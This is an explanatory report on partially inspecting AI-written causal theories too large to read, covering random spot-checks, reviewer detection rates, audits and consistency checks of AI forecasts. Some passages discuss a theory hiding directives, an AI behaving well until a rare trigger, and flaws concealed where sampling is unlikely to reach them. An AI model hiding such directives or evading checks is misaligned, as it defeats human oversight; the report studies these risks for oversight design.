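# Overseeing AI-written theories too large to read: spot-checks, queries, local explanations and summaries

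## What is an AI theory that nobody can read whole, and what would reading it have caught?

An AI-written theory is an explicit set of claims, in words, mathematics or code, about how part of the world works. People or programs can derive predictions from it. Some proposals for safe AI would have machines write such theories so that people can inspect them for mistakes or signs of danger. Most current AI systems instead keep what they have learned in the weights of a neural network, which are billions of numbers that people can't understand by reading them.

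A theory of one disease might fill a few pages, but a theory of medicine, or of how people and machines behave, could run to millions of claims, more than anyone could finish inspecting. A theory is unsurveyable when no person or feasible team could read and check all of it. Partial inspection is any check that covers less than the whole theory.

### The Scientist AI proposal

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), sets out a detailed design of this kind. They argue that AI systems trained to act and pursue goals may come to deceive people and escape control. Their alternative, the Scientist AI, would explain observations and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, founded the Montreal non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to build it. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027,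 according to Be Giant's article *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026), so the very large theories are still hypothetical.

The 2025 design has two parts, a world model that generates theories and an inference machine that answers questions.

The world model starts from a fixed body of observations. Many of these are texts, and texts contain errors and lies, so the design records only that somebody wrote a statement. The statement's truth is one possible cause of somebody writing it, along with others such as the writer's intentions. The world model then proposes theories that would explain the observations. Each theory is a causal model, which is a network of mechanisms. A mechanism is a rule stating how one variable depends on its direct causes. Examples include "rain wets the grass" and a formula that gives the level of a drug in the blood from the dose and the time since the patient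 took it.

Several theories usually fit the same observations, and the world model keeps all the plausible ones, each with a weight:

weight of a theory ∝ (probability of the observations if the theory is true) × 2^(−length in bits)

Here ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing every weight by the total makes the weights add up to 1. Each extra bit of length halves a theory's weight, so ten extra bits divide it by 1,024. This weighting combines Bayes' rule with a numerical form of Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations.

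The inference machine takes a question and returns a probability, ideally the weighted average of all the theories' predictions. A guardrail can use that probability to block any action whose predicted chance of harm is above a limit, say 5%. Suppose two theories fit the records equally well, but one puts the chance of harm at 1% and the other at 90%. If they are equally long, the average is just over 45% and the guardrail blocks the action. If the theory predicting 90% is three bits longer, it gets an eighth of the other's weight and the average drops to 11%, which is still enough to block the action. A system that used only the best theory, in this case the shorter one, would have reported 1% and let the action through.

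If the theory is ten bits longer, though, the average falls to about 1.1% and the action goes ahead. A few bits can decide whether the action goes ahead, and a theory's length depends on the language the machine writes it in. Bengio and colleagues call the choice of that language an important question but do not settle it.

Nobody can compute the average exactly, because there are too many theories and too many unstated circumstances. For example, it is easy to say how likely grass is to be wet if it rains, but to say how likely rain is, given wet grass, one has to consider snow, sleet, sprinklers and everything else that wets grass. So the inference machine is a second neural network that approximates the average, trained partly on artificial examples that the world model generates. Researchers have shown that neural networks can sample causal models roughly in proportion to their weights,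 but Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this work covers only theories of single domains, short enough for a small network to write out.

### An explicit theory and an opaque network

The game of Go illustrates the contrast between the two parts. Its rules fit on a page of code and are a complete theory of which moves lead to which positions. But no computer can play perfectly, and AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players, needed large neural networks to approximate perfect play. Similarly, the basic equations of physics are short, but working out the properties of a single molecule from them can take a compute-heavy simulation or a large neural network. Bengio and colleagues conclude that describing how the world works takes far less information than answering questions about it.

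Any overseer can read the page of Go rules and spot a wrong rule, but they won't learn from it why AlphaGo chose a particular move.

The 2025 paper argues that the Scientist AI's theories will tend to be interpretable, because the weighting favours compact theories with few causes per variable, as human scientists do. But it concedes that the answer to a particular question will often remain uninterpretable. Similarly, a physicist may know the mechanism behind flowing water and still judge a stream's course by an intuition that is hard to put into words. To address this, the paper proposes letting users question the system repeatedly, getting more detail each time. A perfect reading of the theory would therefore check what the answers are supposed to be based on, but not whether the inference machine had followed the theory in any given case.

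Some mechanisms may also be hard to read. Where human science has found no neat law, a mechanism may contain a complicated numerical formula, and as a last resort the world model could include the parameters of a small learned predictor. Such a passage would be long, so the weighting penalizes it, but it would still be favored if nothing shorter explained the data equally well. Bengio and colleagues claim that the result would be much more interpretable than one large network, which is reasonable but more modest than claiming that people could read the whole theory.

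### Why clear parts can make an unreadable whole

A theory of a complicated world can be long even if a preference for brevity has removed all the padding. Suppose a new mechanism takes 200 bits to write. Adding it divides the theory's weight by 2^200. But if the mechanism makes each relevant observation just 1% more probable, about 14,000 observations make up the loss, and after that the longer theory has more weight than the shorter one. A machine that learns from most of what people have written and measured will have enough data to justify a great many mechanisms.

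Bengio and colleagues also expect the weighting to favour "a large number of simpler and specialized causal mechanisms", each with as few variables as possible. This makes each part easy to read, but it also increases the number of parts.

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes two properties of a model. A model is decomposable if each part has an intuitive explanation, and simulatable if a person can take in the whole model at once and step through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. A long enough list of rules is decomposable but not simulatable, and Lipton suggests that an unwieldy rule list may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Simulatability is limited by the reader's capacity, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) ties it to the mental load of tracing a decision.

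Lipton notes that a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, can have an enormous number of branches while any single case passes through only a few. So a person might follow how a model reached one answer even if the whole model is too big to read. Whether that works for a causal theory depends on how many mechanisms bear on the answer. The inference machine is also supposed to average over many theories at once, which may make an answer harder to follow.

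### What a full reading would catch

If a competent person read the whole theory, they would have five jobs, some of which would require much more of the text than others.

The most obvious reason to read a theory is to find false mechanisms. Lipton retells a case that Caruana and colleagues reported in 2015, in which a model trained on hospital records predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. If the model had been a written theory with the line "asthma protects pneumonia patients", a doctor would have struck out that line on sight. The doctor would have needed little else from the theory to make that judgement, so this job is easy to divide among many readers.

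The same case shows why a reader must also notice missing mechanisms. The asthmatic patients did die less often, because doctors treated them more aggressively, and the model had left out the treatment. A missing mechanism is much harder to spot than a wrong one, because someone who has read half of a theory cannot tell whether the mechanism for treatment is missing or in the other half. A text search helps only a reader who already suspects the gap and knows what words the machine would have used. Gaps are also likely. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for good theories to mapping the world's mountains with only an altimeter, where nobody can be sure of having found every mountain without visiting every spot. They would supply the system with every existing human theory so that it doesn't forget known ideas, but this wouldn't address unknown ones.

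How the parts interact also matters. In another of Lipton's examples, a model may link vaccination with higher or lower flu risk depending on whether it also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Nobody can judge the link without knowing what else is in the model. Bengio and colleagues expect that imperfect training could leave slight inconsistencies in how the pieces of a theory fit together. Current attempts face a cruder version of this problem. *Large Causal Models from Large Language Models* (Mahadevan, 2025) describes a system that extracts causal claims from a language model and has to piece them together from material that is "isolated, fragmented, potentially ambiguous and possibly conflicting".

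Readers also have to check that terms mean what they think they mean. "Treated" might mean that a doctor prescribed a drug in one mechanism and that the patient took it in another. "Harm" might include financial ruin in one place and only bodily injury elsewhere, which matters a great deal if a guardrail relies on the word. In *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview from 2026, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues expect the reuse of words across many contexts to anchor their meaning. That may well help the machine, but a person who checks one passage sees only one of those contexts. The computational biologist Matthew Carter raises a deeper worry in *The Legibility Problem* (2026), where he warns that AI-made science may use concepts that match none of ours. The claim that theories will tend to be interpretable is weakest here, because under the weighting formula a strange concept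 that shortens the theory gains weight just as a familiar one would.

Finally, a full reading would reveal the agents and goals in the theory that matter for safety. Any good theory of the world has to describe people, companies and other AI systems, so the presence of an agent is not itself a fault. The reader would look for problems such as an AI system that behaves well until some rare condition holds, or a hidden directive mixed in with the explanations. Bengio and colleagues think hidden directives are unlikely. Ten bits of instructions would cut a theory's weight by a factor of 1,024, an elaborate plan would need many more bits, and working out the plan would use computation that the system needs for accurate prediction. They also write that this threat needs more research. Their argument is strong for the ideal weights of theories, but a trained network only approximates those weights.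 Someone who read the actual text could check it for directives without relying on the approximation.

### A theory of one million mechanisms

If a theory contains 1,000,000 mechanisms and a reviewer checks 10,000 a year, one full reading takes 100 reviewer-years. At that rate, the reviewer checks about 45 mechanisms each working day and spends about ten minutes on each, which is fast for judging whether a scientific claim is true.

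A million is a realistic size. In *Mining Natural Language Internet Data for Causality*, Hagen and Allein (2026) automatically built a graph of 198,641 causal claims and counterclaims, which would take the same reviewer 20 years to read. *Causals* (2026) presents a graph of 1,272,418 links drawn from the news, which would take 127 years, and cites an older collection, CauseNet, whose 11.6 million causal relations would take 1,160 years. These collections contain claims people have made, including contradictory ones, and no machine relies on them as its theory of the world, but they show that producing causal statements by the million is already routine.

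Checking has not kept up with AI-written theories, even at a much smaller scale. Jansen, Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale*, had an AI system write 2,856 short theories, most with one or two laws each, drawing in part on 13,744 scientific papers. They judged it infeasible to test thousands of theories with new experiments, so they had language models grade the laws and compare their predictions with papers published later. When the system worked from the literature and aimed for accuracy, 51% of its laws had at least one relevant later paper. When it aimed for novelty, only 16% did, so the most novel claims, which people would most want to check, were checked least.

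A government or a large company could afford to have 100 reviewers read the million mechanisms in a year, and this would work fairly well for finding false mechanisms. But each reviewer would see only 1% of the theory. If the mechanisms were assigned at random, two that conflict would go to the same reviewer about one time in a hundred. Assigning them by subject would help reviewers find conflicts within a subject, but nobody would be checking for conflicts between subjects. A million mechanisms make about 500 billion pairs, so comparing them all at the same rate would take 50 million reviewer-years. Most pairs are unrelated, but somebody has to know which ones are related. In that sense the theory is unsurveyable even if every line has a reader, and trusting it raises a question that mathematicians already face with proofs that only a computer has checked.

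The example also understates the overseers' difficulty, because it assumes a single finished text. The Scientist AI would keep many rival theories and reweight them whenever new data came in, so a year-long reading could be out of date before it ended. There may be no full text at all. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) bases its formal safety argument mainly on how the system is trained. Its causal model has too many variables to be an explicit list of equations, so the paper treats the model as a program that produces the mechanism for whichever variable one asks about. In LawZero's overview, the system likewise writes out fragments of a world model that was previously only implicit in its probability estimates. LawZero calls the system's predictions "transparent, auditable and verifiable". People auditing a theory of this size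 would have to work from pieces of it.

There are five main ways of doing that:

- In a spot-check, people review fragments of the theory, usually drawn at random.
- A query asks the system what the theory implies in a given situation.
- A local explanation gives an account of why the system returned one particular answer, which in the 2026 design is the work of a component called the Explainer.
- A hierarchical summary is a tree of summaries in which each level condenses the one below, down to the theory's own text.
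- In a debate, AI systems argue opposite sides of a claim and point a human judge to the passages that matter.

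## What does checking a random sample of fragments establish?

The spot-check is the simplest kind of partial inspection. Because a random draw favours no part of the theory, what reviewers find in the sample is evidence about the mechanisms nobody read. (Drawing random questions to put to the system is a separate check with different weaknesses.)

### The chance of finding a flaw

Let p be the share of mechanisms that are flawed. Let d be the detection rate, which is the probability that a reviewer who reads a flawed mechanism notices the flaw. One draw turns up a flaw only if the mechanism is flawed and the reviewer notices, which has probability p × d. So a draw turns up nothing with probability 1 − pd, and n draws in a row turn up nothing with probability (1 − pd)^n. The chance of finding at least one flaw is what remains:

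chance of finding at least one flaw = 1 − (1 − pd)^n

This treats the draws as independent, which is close enough while the sample is a small part of the theory.

If 1,000 of the theory's million mechanisms are flawed, p is 0.1%. A reviewer who checks 10,000 mechanisms a year can check a random sample of 3,000 in under four months. If this reviewer never misses a flaw, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.999^3,000, or 95%. If the reviewer notices only three flaws in ten, the chance drops to 59%.

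Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) use the same formula in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. They want independent auditors to pick pieces of AI-written research at AI companies and question the staff responsible, to see whether anyone understands the work. If staff would fail a quarter of such audits, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of exposing at least one failure. If they would fail 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits. For rarer failures, they advise auditors to look for signs of risk as well as sampling at random. If a flaw affects 0.1% of a theory's mechanisms, a 99% chance of finding an affected mechanism requires about 4,600 random draws, even with a perfect reviewer.

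### When reviewers find nothing

Suppose reviewers check the sample and every mechanism looks fine. The formula then gives a limit on how bad the rest can be. Statisticians usually ask which values of p would make a clean sample surprising, meaning that it would happen less than 5% of the time. With a perfect reviewer, the borderline value satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the "rule of three", which Hanley set out in 1983. With an imperfect reviewer, pd replaces p, and the limit on p becomes 3/(nd).

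If a sample of 3,000 is clean, the limit is 0.1% when d = 1, so the theory may still contain up to about 1,000 flawed mechanisms. When d = 0.3, the limit is 0.33%, or about 3,300 flawed mechanisms. The "95% confidence" means that if the theory had more flaws than the limit, the check would have found at least one of them at least 95% of the time. The actual number of flaws may be lower than the limit.

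Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, used the rule to warn surgeons. They collected published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured major blood vessel. Some of the surgeons had already declared the technique the method of choice, but the highest true rate consistent with the data ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, depending on the series.

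The formula doesn't include the theory's size, so a clean sample of 3,000 gives the same 0.1% limit for a theory of ten million mechanisms as for one of a million. A very large theory therefore doesn't need a larger sample for the same limit. But the number of flaws that may remain grows with the theory, from 1,000 to 10,000 in this case.

In practice, reviewers would probably find some flaws. If they find three in 3,000 mechanisms and d = 0.3, the best estimate is that the whole theory contains about 3,300 flaws, with a 95% upper limit of about 8,600. Correcting those three barely reduces the total, so spot-checks can measure a theory's quality but would improve it only very slowly.

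### Common flaws and rare grave ones

The formula gives these chances of finding at least one flaw when reviewers check 3,000 mechanisms out of a million:

| Flawed mechanisms in the theory | Perfect reviewer (d = 1) | Typical reviewer (d = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.09% |
| 100 | 26% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 59% |
| 3,300 | over 99.9% | 95% |

The top row matters most for safety. If a single mechanism is fatal, for example because it wrongly rates a dangerous kind of experiment as harmless, the sample has a 0.3% chance of including it. A perfect reviewer would need 95 years to read the 950,000 mechanisms required for a 95% chance of finding it. A reviewer with a detection rate of 0.3 would probably miss it even after reading the whole theory.

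Sampling bounds the number of flaws but doesn't account for their severity, so a wrong boiling point counts the same as a wrong claim about which drugs stop the heart. That's fine for some uses. If people use the theory as a reference work and look up entries more or less at random, a 0.1% limit on flawed entries also limits how often they will read a wrong one. But a guardrail may use the same few mechanisms about harm in every decision, so a single flaw could affect many decisions. Anyone who searches for a plan that the guardrail will approve is also likely to find one that it approves only because a mechanism is wrong.

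### How often reviewers notice a flaw

Nobody seems to have measured d for AI-written causal theories. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers planted errors in scientific papers and counted how many reviewers reported.

People are bad at spotting errors. In 1998 Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight errors to a paper, and no reviewer spotted more than five, according to *The Peer Review Process*, a history of the practice. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues reported a larger trial with 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. Each reviewer received three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors in its methods. On average they found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, so d was about 0.3. Some reviewers had training, face to face or from a self-taught package,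 but it had little effect. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, looked at ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that it may slightly improve error detection.

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) reports more recent figures for people, from three experiments run by a team of AI agents and one human. The human caught 12%, 12% and 26% of the agents' errors. These were natural errors, and the agents caught many themselves, so the human might have caught more working alone. The human was most useful when finding an error required scientific judgement or looking at the plotted results.

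Better tools can help a lot. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) asked people to find errors planted in AI-generated research. Some participants had only the paper and the code, while others could also question an AI "audit agent" with access to the full record of the work. The proportion of findings that matched planted errors was nine times as high in the second group. We can't work out d from this ratio alone, but the result suggests that reviewers of a theory should get the evidence behind each mechanism along with its text.

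AI reviewers working alone now do much better than people did in the older trials. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker found 60% of 90 planted mistakes. People also examined 316 of the mistakes it reported in other papers and confirmed 83% of them. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 AI reviewing systems on 30 recent preprints containing 357 planted errors. The best detection rates were 71% in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning.

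Detection rates in that test varied widely, which matters for anyone who wants to put a single number on d. Given the same one-sentence instruction, three leading models found 61%, 37% and 12% of the astrophysics errors. The strongest systems found between 57% and 73% of the errors that Zubeldia and colleagues had deliberately made subtle. Errors about what a cited paper had shown were the hardest to find. Even a system that had to fetch and read the cited papers caught only 47% of them in astrophysics. A false mechanism may well resemble this kind of error, since it can look sensible until someone compares it with the evidence.

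Omissions are even harder to catch. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by deleting text. The best of 11 AI systems caught 71, and all 11 together caught 93. The seven that no system caught were all deletions, including the removal of a statement that the researchers had reported every measure they took. These systems had the whole paper to read, but a random sample of mechanisms can never include one that the theory lacks, so for this kind of flaw d is close to zero and a larger sample hardly helps.

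### More reviewers, and AI reviewers that read everything

One remedy is to have several reviewers check each mechanism. If each notices 30% of flaws and they miss flaws independently, two will catch 51% and three will catch 66%. But reviewers who tend to miss the same flaws add much less. When Litvak ran the same models three times, the repeats found nothing new, and the gain came from combining different systems. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a panel of nine AI judges whose errors were so similar that the panel was worth about two independent votes. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), Kim, Yoon and colleagues had 45 scientists rate reviews of 82 papers. They found that the criticisms of different AI reviewers overlapped by 21%, compared with 3% for different human reviewers.

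*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes an AI-assisted proof in which an AI tool called OSVerify found a major error. The model that had drafted the proof fixed the error, and three further reviews by ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found another error, which invalidated the proof.

Planted errors may also be easier to notice than the ones an AI system would make. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that training on human feedback rewards research that looks right to human judges, so the errors that survive will tend to be the ones people don't spot. The Scientist AI's theories are supposed to be judged against data rather than by human approval, which should weaken this effect. Still, 0.3 for an unaided person is better treated as optimistic than cautious.

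AI reviewers are also cheap enough to make sampling unnecessary. The best system in Litvak's test cost about $0.30 a paper. Even if checking one mechanism cost as much as checking a whole paper, checking a million would cost $300,000. If d were 0.7 for the fatal mechanism, an AI reviewer that checked all million would have a 70% chance of catching it, compared with 0.3% at best for humans checking a random sample of 3,000.

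That's a huge improvement, but one false alarm per hundred mechanisms would leave people with 10,000 complaints to settle, a year's work for one person. Trust in the theory would also depend on a second AI system that nobody can read, and which may share blind spots with the system that wrote the theory. Human spot-checks would then be most useful for testing the AI reviewer. Overseers could plant known flaws to measure how many it catches, and have people check a random sample of the mechanisms it passed.

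### Choosing what to check

Reviewers can choose a better sample, for example by making it more likely to include mechanisms that could do more harm if wrong. Suppose they mark 10,000 of the million mechanisms as high-stakes and spend 2,000 of their 3,000 checks on those. The chance of drawing the fatal mechanism rises from 0.3% to 20% if it is among the marked ones, but falls to 0.1% if it isn't.

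The marked group is 1% of the theory, so this helps on average as long as the marking is any better than random, which is an easy condition to meet. It is less reliable against a deliberately hidden flaw, because the best place to hide one is in a mechanism that looks unimportant. Letting the system that wrote the theory do the marking would also be unwise. Bodkin and colleagues would let auditors choose fragments by importance, novelty or signs of trouble, but they recommend keeping part of the sample random.

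Stratified sampling divides the theory into subjects and draws a fixed number of mechanisms from each, which helps when errors cluster. A small subject might have 1,000 mechanisms, half of them wrong because the machine modeled the whole area badly. A plain sample of 3,000 would include about three mechanisms from this subject, and a reviewer with a detection rate of 0.3 would have only a 36% chance of noticing any of the 500 flaws. If the 3,000 checks were split evenly among 30 subjects, the same reviewer would notice about 15 of them. However, 100 checks set a weaker limit on each subject's flaw rate than 3,000 set for the whole theory. A clean result rules out only flaw rates above 3% if the reviewer catches every flaw, or above 10% with a detection rate of 0.3. The method also assumes that errors cluster by subject, which may be false if the machine's mistakes cut across human disciplines.

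Election officials have a stricter method, the risk-limiting audit, which the statistician Philip Stark pioneered and Colorado first used statewide in 2017. In one common version, officials draw paper ballots at random and compare each with the machine's record of it. They continue until they have strong evidence that the announced winner really won. If they never get it, they count all the ballots by hand. The "risk limit", say 5%, is the largest chance that the audit will leave a wrong result uncorrected.

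The rule of three shows why this can take so few ballots. If the winner's lead is 2% of the votes, the machines must have misread at least 1% of the ballots for the result to be wrong, since moving one vote from one candidate to the other changes the lead by two. About 300 ballots without a discrepancy are enough to rule that out with 95% confidence, even if millions of people voted. (Real audits need slightly more.)

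This works because an election has a margin. One misread ballot can't change the result unless the race is almost tied, whereas one false mechanism can reverse a guardrail's decision. Officials can also nearly always agree on what a ballot shows, so d is close to 1. They can fall back on a full count, but nobody can check all of an unsurveyable theory. Something similar might work for an answer that depends on many mechanisms with small effects, though somebody would first have to show that no single mechanism dominates.

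### What sampling takes for granted

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. At the second level, auditors spend months with a company and repeat a sample of its internal tests. Brundage and colleagues warn that such an audit can't detect long-running concealment, undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud or problems in systems outside the sample. The auditors have to assume that the areas they sampled are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving them.

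Drawing mechanisms at random from a list needs weaker assumptions. It doesn't matter where the flaws are, and an author who can't predict the draw can't keep flaws out of the sample. But the list must be complete, and the author must finalize it before the draw. The 2026 Scientist AI design makes this difficult, because its model produces a mechanism only when somebody asks about a variable. Overseers would need a full list of variables and evidence that the mechanism a reviewer sees is the one behind the system's predictions.

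Brundage and colleagues point out how easy it is to audit "what is most legible rather than what is most risk-relevant". Reviewers of a theory might be tempted to skip any mechanism that turns out to be an unreadable formula and draw another. The result would then apply only to the readable part of the theory. Reviewers can avoid this by counting a mechanism as flawed whenever they can't judge it. Even then, they learn little from a clean sample about how the mechanisms combine.

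### Proofs in which every error spreads

In one setting, a few random checks can catch a single error in a very long text. In the early 1990s, computer scientists proved the PCP theorem, named after "probabilistically checkable proofs". It shows how to rewrite any formal proof in a longer form that a checker can test by reading a few randomly chosen bits. The checker always accepts a correct proof, and rejects any attempted proof of a false statement at least half the time. Twenty independent tests reduce the chance of wrongly accepting such an attempt to less than one in a million, however long the proof is.

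The rewriting spreads every step of the proof over the whole text. A list of 1,000 numbers can illustrate how this is possible. If the numbers are plotted in order as points on a graph, exactly one polynomial of degree 999 or less passes through all of them. The list can then be replaced by the height of that curve at a million positions. Two different curves of this kind can meet at no more than 999 positions, so changing a single number in the list changes at least 999,001 of the million heights. Anyone who compares the heights before and after the change at one random position has at least a 99.9% chance of seeing a difference, compared with 0.1% for the original lists.

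Probabilistically checkable proofs use a more elaborate version of this encoding and turn the rules of logic into equations that the encoded values must satisfy. An invalid step violates one of the equations, and the encoding spreads the error so widely that a random test is likely to detect it. Other random tests check that the text is an encoding of the right kind.

Encoding a theory this way would let a sample reveal the fatal mechanism without including it, but only if the mechanism broke a rule that a computer can check. A computer can check whether each step of a formal proof follows from the earlier ones, but no formal rule settles whether asthma protects pneumonia patients, because that depends on what happens to the patients. A theory containing this claim could be consistent and correctly encoded, and it would then pass every test.

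The method could still check calculations about a theory, such as the probability the theory assigns to a set of hospital records. It could also confirm that the inference machine ran as designed when it produced an answer. But the machine only approximates what the theories imply, and the approximation can be poor even when the machine runs as designed.

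## What does asking the theory questions establish?

Unlike a spot-check, which tests the text of the theory, a query tests the answers that the system derives from it, such as how likely a patient is to die or whether a reactor will overheat if an operator closes a valve. Queries suit a theory too large to read because one answer may depend on mechanisms from many parts of it, including combinations that no reviewer would think to read together. They also take little effort, since a machine can answer millions of them.

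Overseers can check the theory's answers against outcomes they already know, or against one another for consistency. They can also ask what a proposed action would do before anyone takes it.

### Predictions with known outcomes

The most direct test is to ask the system about events whose outcomes people know but its data don't include. One outcome is little evidence of whether a probability was good. If the system gives rain a 30% chance and it rains, the answer may still have been good, so testers score many answers together. A common measure, the Brier score, takes the difference between each probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), squares it, and averages the results. A system that is certain and right every time scores 0, and one that answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

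Scientist AI suits this kind of test fairly well. Anything observed after the training data's cut-off can serve as a fresh test, because it can enter only a later training run. But only some questions have outcomes to check against. Checking a forecast about 2040 means waiting until 2040, and it would be wrong to release a dangerous virus to check a forecast about it.

### Answers that conflict

Overseers can test answers against each other without knowing any outcomes. Suppose they ask separately about two events. The system says that A has a 70% chance, that B has a 60% chance, and that "A and B" has a 20% chance. A fails to happen 30% of the time and B 40% of the time, so at least one of them fails to happen at most 70% of the time. Both must therefore happen at least 30% of the time, and the answer of 20% is impossible. The general rule is

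P(A) + P(B) − 1 ≤ P(A and B) ≤ the smaller of P(A) and P(B)

At least one of the three answers is wrong, although the rule doesn't show which.

Suppose the system gives a 95% probability to A, "asthma protects pneumonia patients", 90% to B, "hospitals can safely send pneumonia patients with asthma home", and 88% to "A and B". Given the first two answers, the rules of probability allow anything from 85% to 90% for the third. The answers therefore pass the consistency check, but acting on them would kill people.

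Consistency checks can be even easier to pass than that. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues point out in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) that a forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes several standard checks. Andrews and Sarkar note in *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) that someone certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly consistent.

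### How consistent AI forecasters are

Andrews and Sarkar measured the inconsistency of a model's probabilities by the profit that a gambler could guarantee by betting against them. This profit is zero if the probabilities are consistent. They asked 15 language models about the next day's returns on various stocks. One model gave a 40.00% chance to a small fall, 38.33% to a small rise, and 81.67% to "a small fall or a small rise". At those prices, a gambler could buy a bet that pays $1 on a small fall and another on a small rise for a total of 78.33 cents, then sell a bet that pays $1 on either outcome for 81.67 cents. The gambler would make 3.34 cents whatever happened.

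The guaranteed profit averaged about 0.2 cents per dollar staked for the most consistent model and 20 cents for the least consistent. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, but the more consistent models tended to be more accurate. Irrelevant details in the question could make one model's answers ten times as inconsistent.

Paleka and colleagues ran ten kinds of check on older models. On questions from prediction markets, OpenAI's o1-mini failed 24% of the checks on "A and B". It failed 58% of the checks that its probabilities for an event and the event's opposite add up to 100%, counting as a failure any error at least as bad as giving 50% and 60%.

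Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven recent models on a kind of consistency that Scientist AI is supposed to have. Each model read some records, such as a news source's past reports and how many had proved correct, and then answered related questions in separate conversations. Suppose a model thinks the source has a 60% chance of being careful. It gives a new report a 90% chance of being true if the source is careful and 40% if the source is careless. The report's overall chance of being true should then be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 70%. A model that answers 80% to the direct question has contradicted itself. (Using separate conversations makes the test harder, because a model that can see its earlier answers can make later ones fit. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) likewise treats consistency within a single chat as the weaker requirement.)

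The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the calculated ones by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average. Other models did worse, especially when the records used words such as "usually" instead of numbers and the question combined several linked claims. Four of the seven models were still somewhat inconsistent when Potash reworded the questions, though GPT-6.1 Sol was only slightly so.

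Potash also knew the correct probability for every question, and found that inconsistency was a useful warning of error. Direct answers that clashed badly with the calculated ones were, on average, 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the truth (in log-odds) as those that agreed closely. This is partly arithmetic, since two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. The error tended to be in the direct answer for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and in the calculated one for Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

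The warning may become less useful once developers train for consistency. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted a model's answers to fit its answers to related questions. The adjusted answers were more consistent on the checks used to adjust them, but weren't reliably more accurate or more consistent on other checks. Scientist AI's training would penalize inconsistency directly and also push the answers towards the probabilities that the data support. Accuracy should therefore improve too, but passing a consistency check would be weak evidence that it had.

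### Right answers from wrong theories

Every answer comes from the inference machine, so a query tests the machine's approximation and tests the theory only indirectly.

A wrong theory can produce right answers. For example, the theory that asthma protects pneumonia patients correctly predicts fewer deaths among those with asthma, as long as doctors keep giving them extra treatment. Thousands of hospital records would seem to confirm it. The mistake would show only when a hospital relied on the theory to send those patients home, because the extra treatment would then stop.

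A right theory can also produce wrong answers if the machine lacks the computing power to work out what the theory implies. In the 2025 design, this limit can also affect which theories the machine favours. Bengio and colleagues explain that the inference machine may have to estimate how well each theory fits the data, and that it will tend to underrate theories whose consequences take a lot of computation to work out. They see a benefit in this, because it favours chemistry over quantum physics for questions about large molecules. But the machine could also underrate a true theory relative to a false one that is easier to calculate with.

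Consistency checks can, to some extent, separate errors in the theories from errors in the approximation. If each theory assigns consistent probabilities, so does any weighted average of them, so inconsistent answers must come from the approximation. Bengio and colleagues accept that the 2026 system, whose inference machine they call the Predictor, will never be perfectly consistent in practice. The system can answer a question directly, or more slowly by averaging over relevant statements that the Explainer proposes. A large gap between the two answers means that at least one is a poor approximation, but the theory may be false even if they agree.

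Test results also depend on how testers read the answer. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports an experiment in which an open-weight model, Qwen3.8-27B, gave probabilities for a statement and its negation, which should sum to 1. The sum was off by 0.29 when the researchers took the probabilities from the model's first output token, and by 0.12 when the model stated them in words. The weights were the same in both cases, so a test of one kind of answer may not apply to the other.

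### Asking about an action before taking it

The wording of a guardrail's query about a proposed action matters, because "what happens to patients who go home?" is a different question from "what would happen if we sent this patient home?"

Suppose a hospital treats equal numbers of mild and severe cases. It sends home 90% of the mild cases, of whom 1% die, and 10% of the severe ones, of whom 30% die. Of the patients it sends home, 3.9% die (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30%). If it sent everyone home, 15.5% would die. A guardrail needs the second figure, which statisticians write as P(death | do(send home)), where "do" means that the action is taken whatever the patient's condition.

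The models in Potash's test nearly always handled this adjustment consistently when they had a complete table of counts. In real use there may be no such table, and the system first has to work out that severity matters. If the theory has no mechanism for severity, its answers can be consistent and still give 3.9%.

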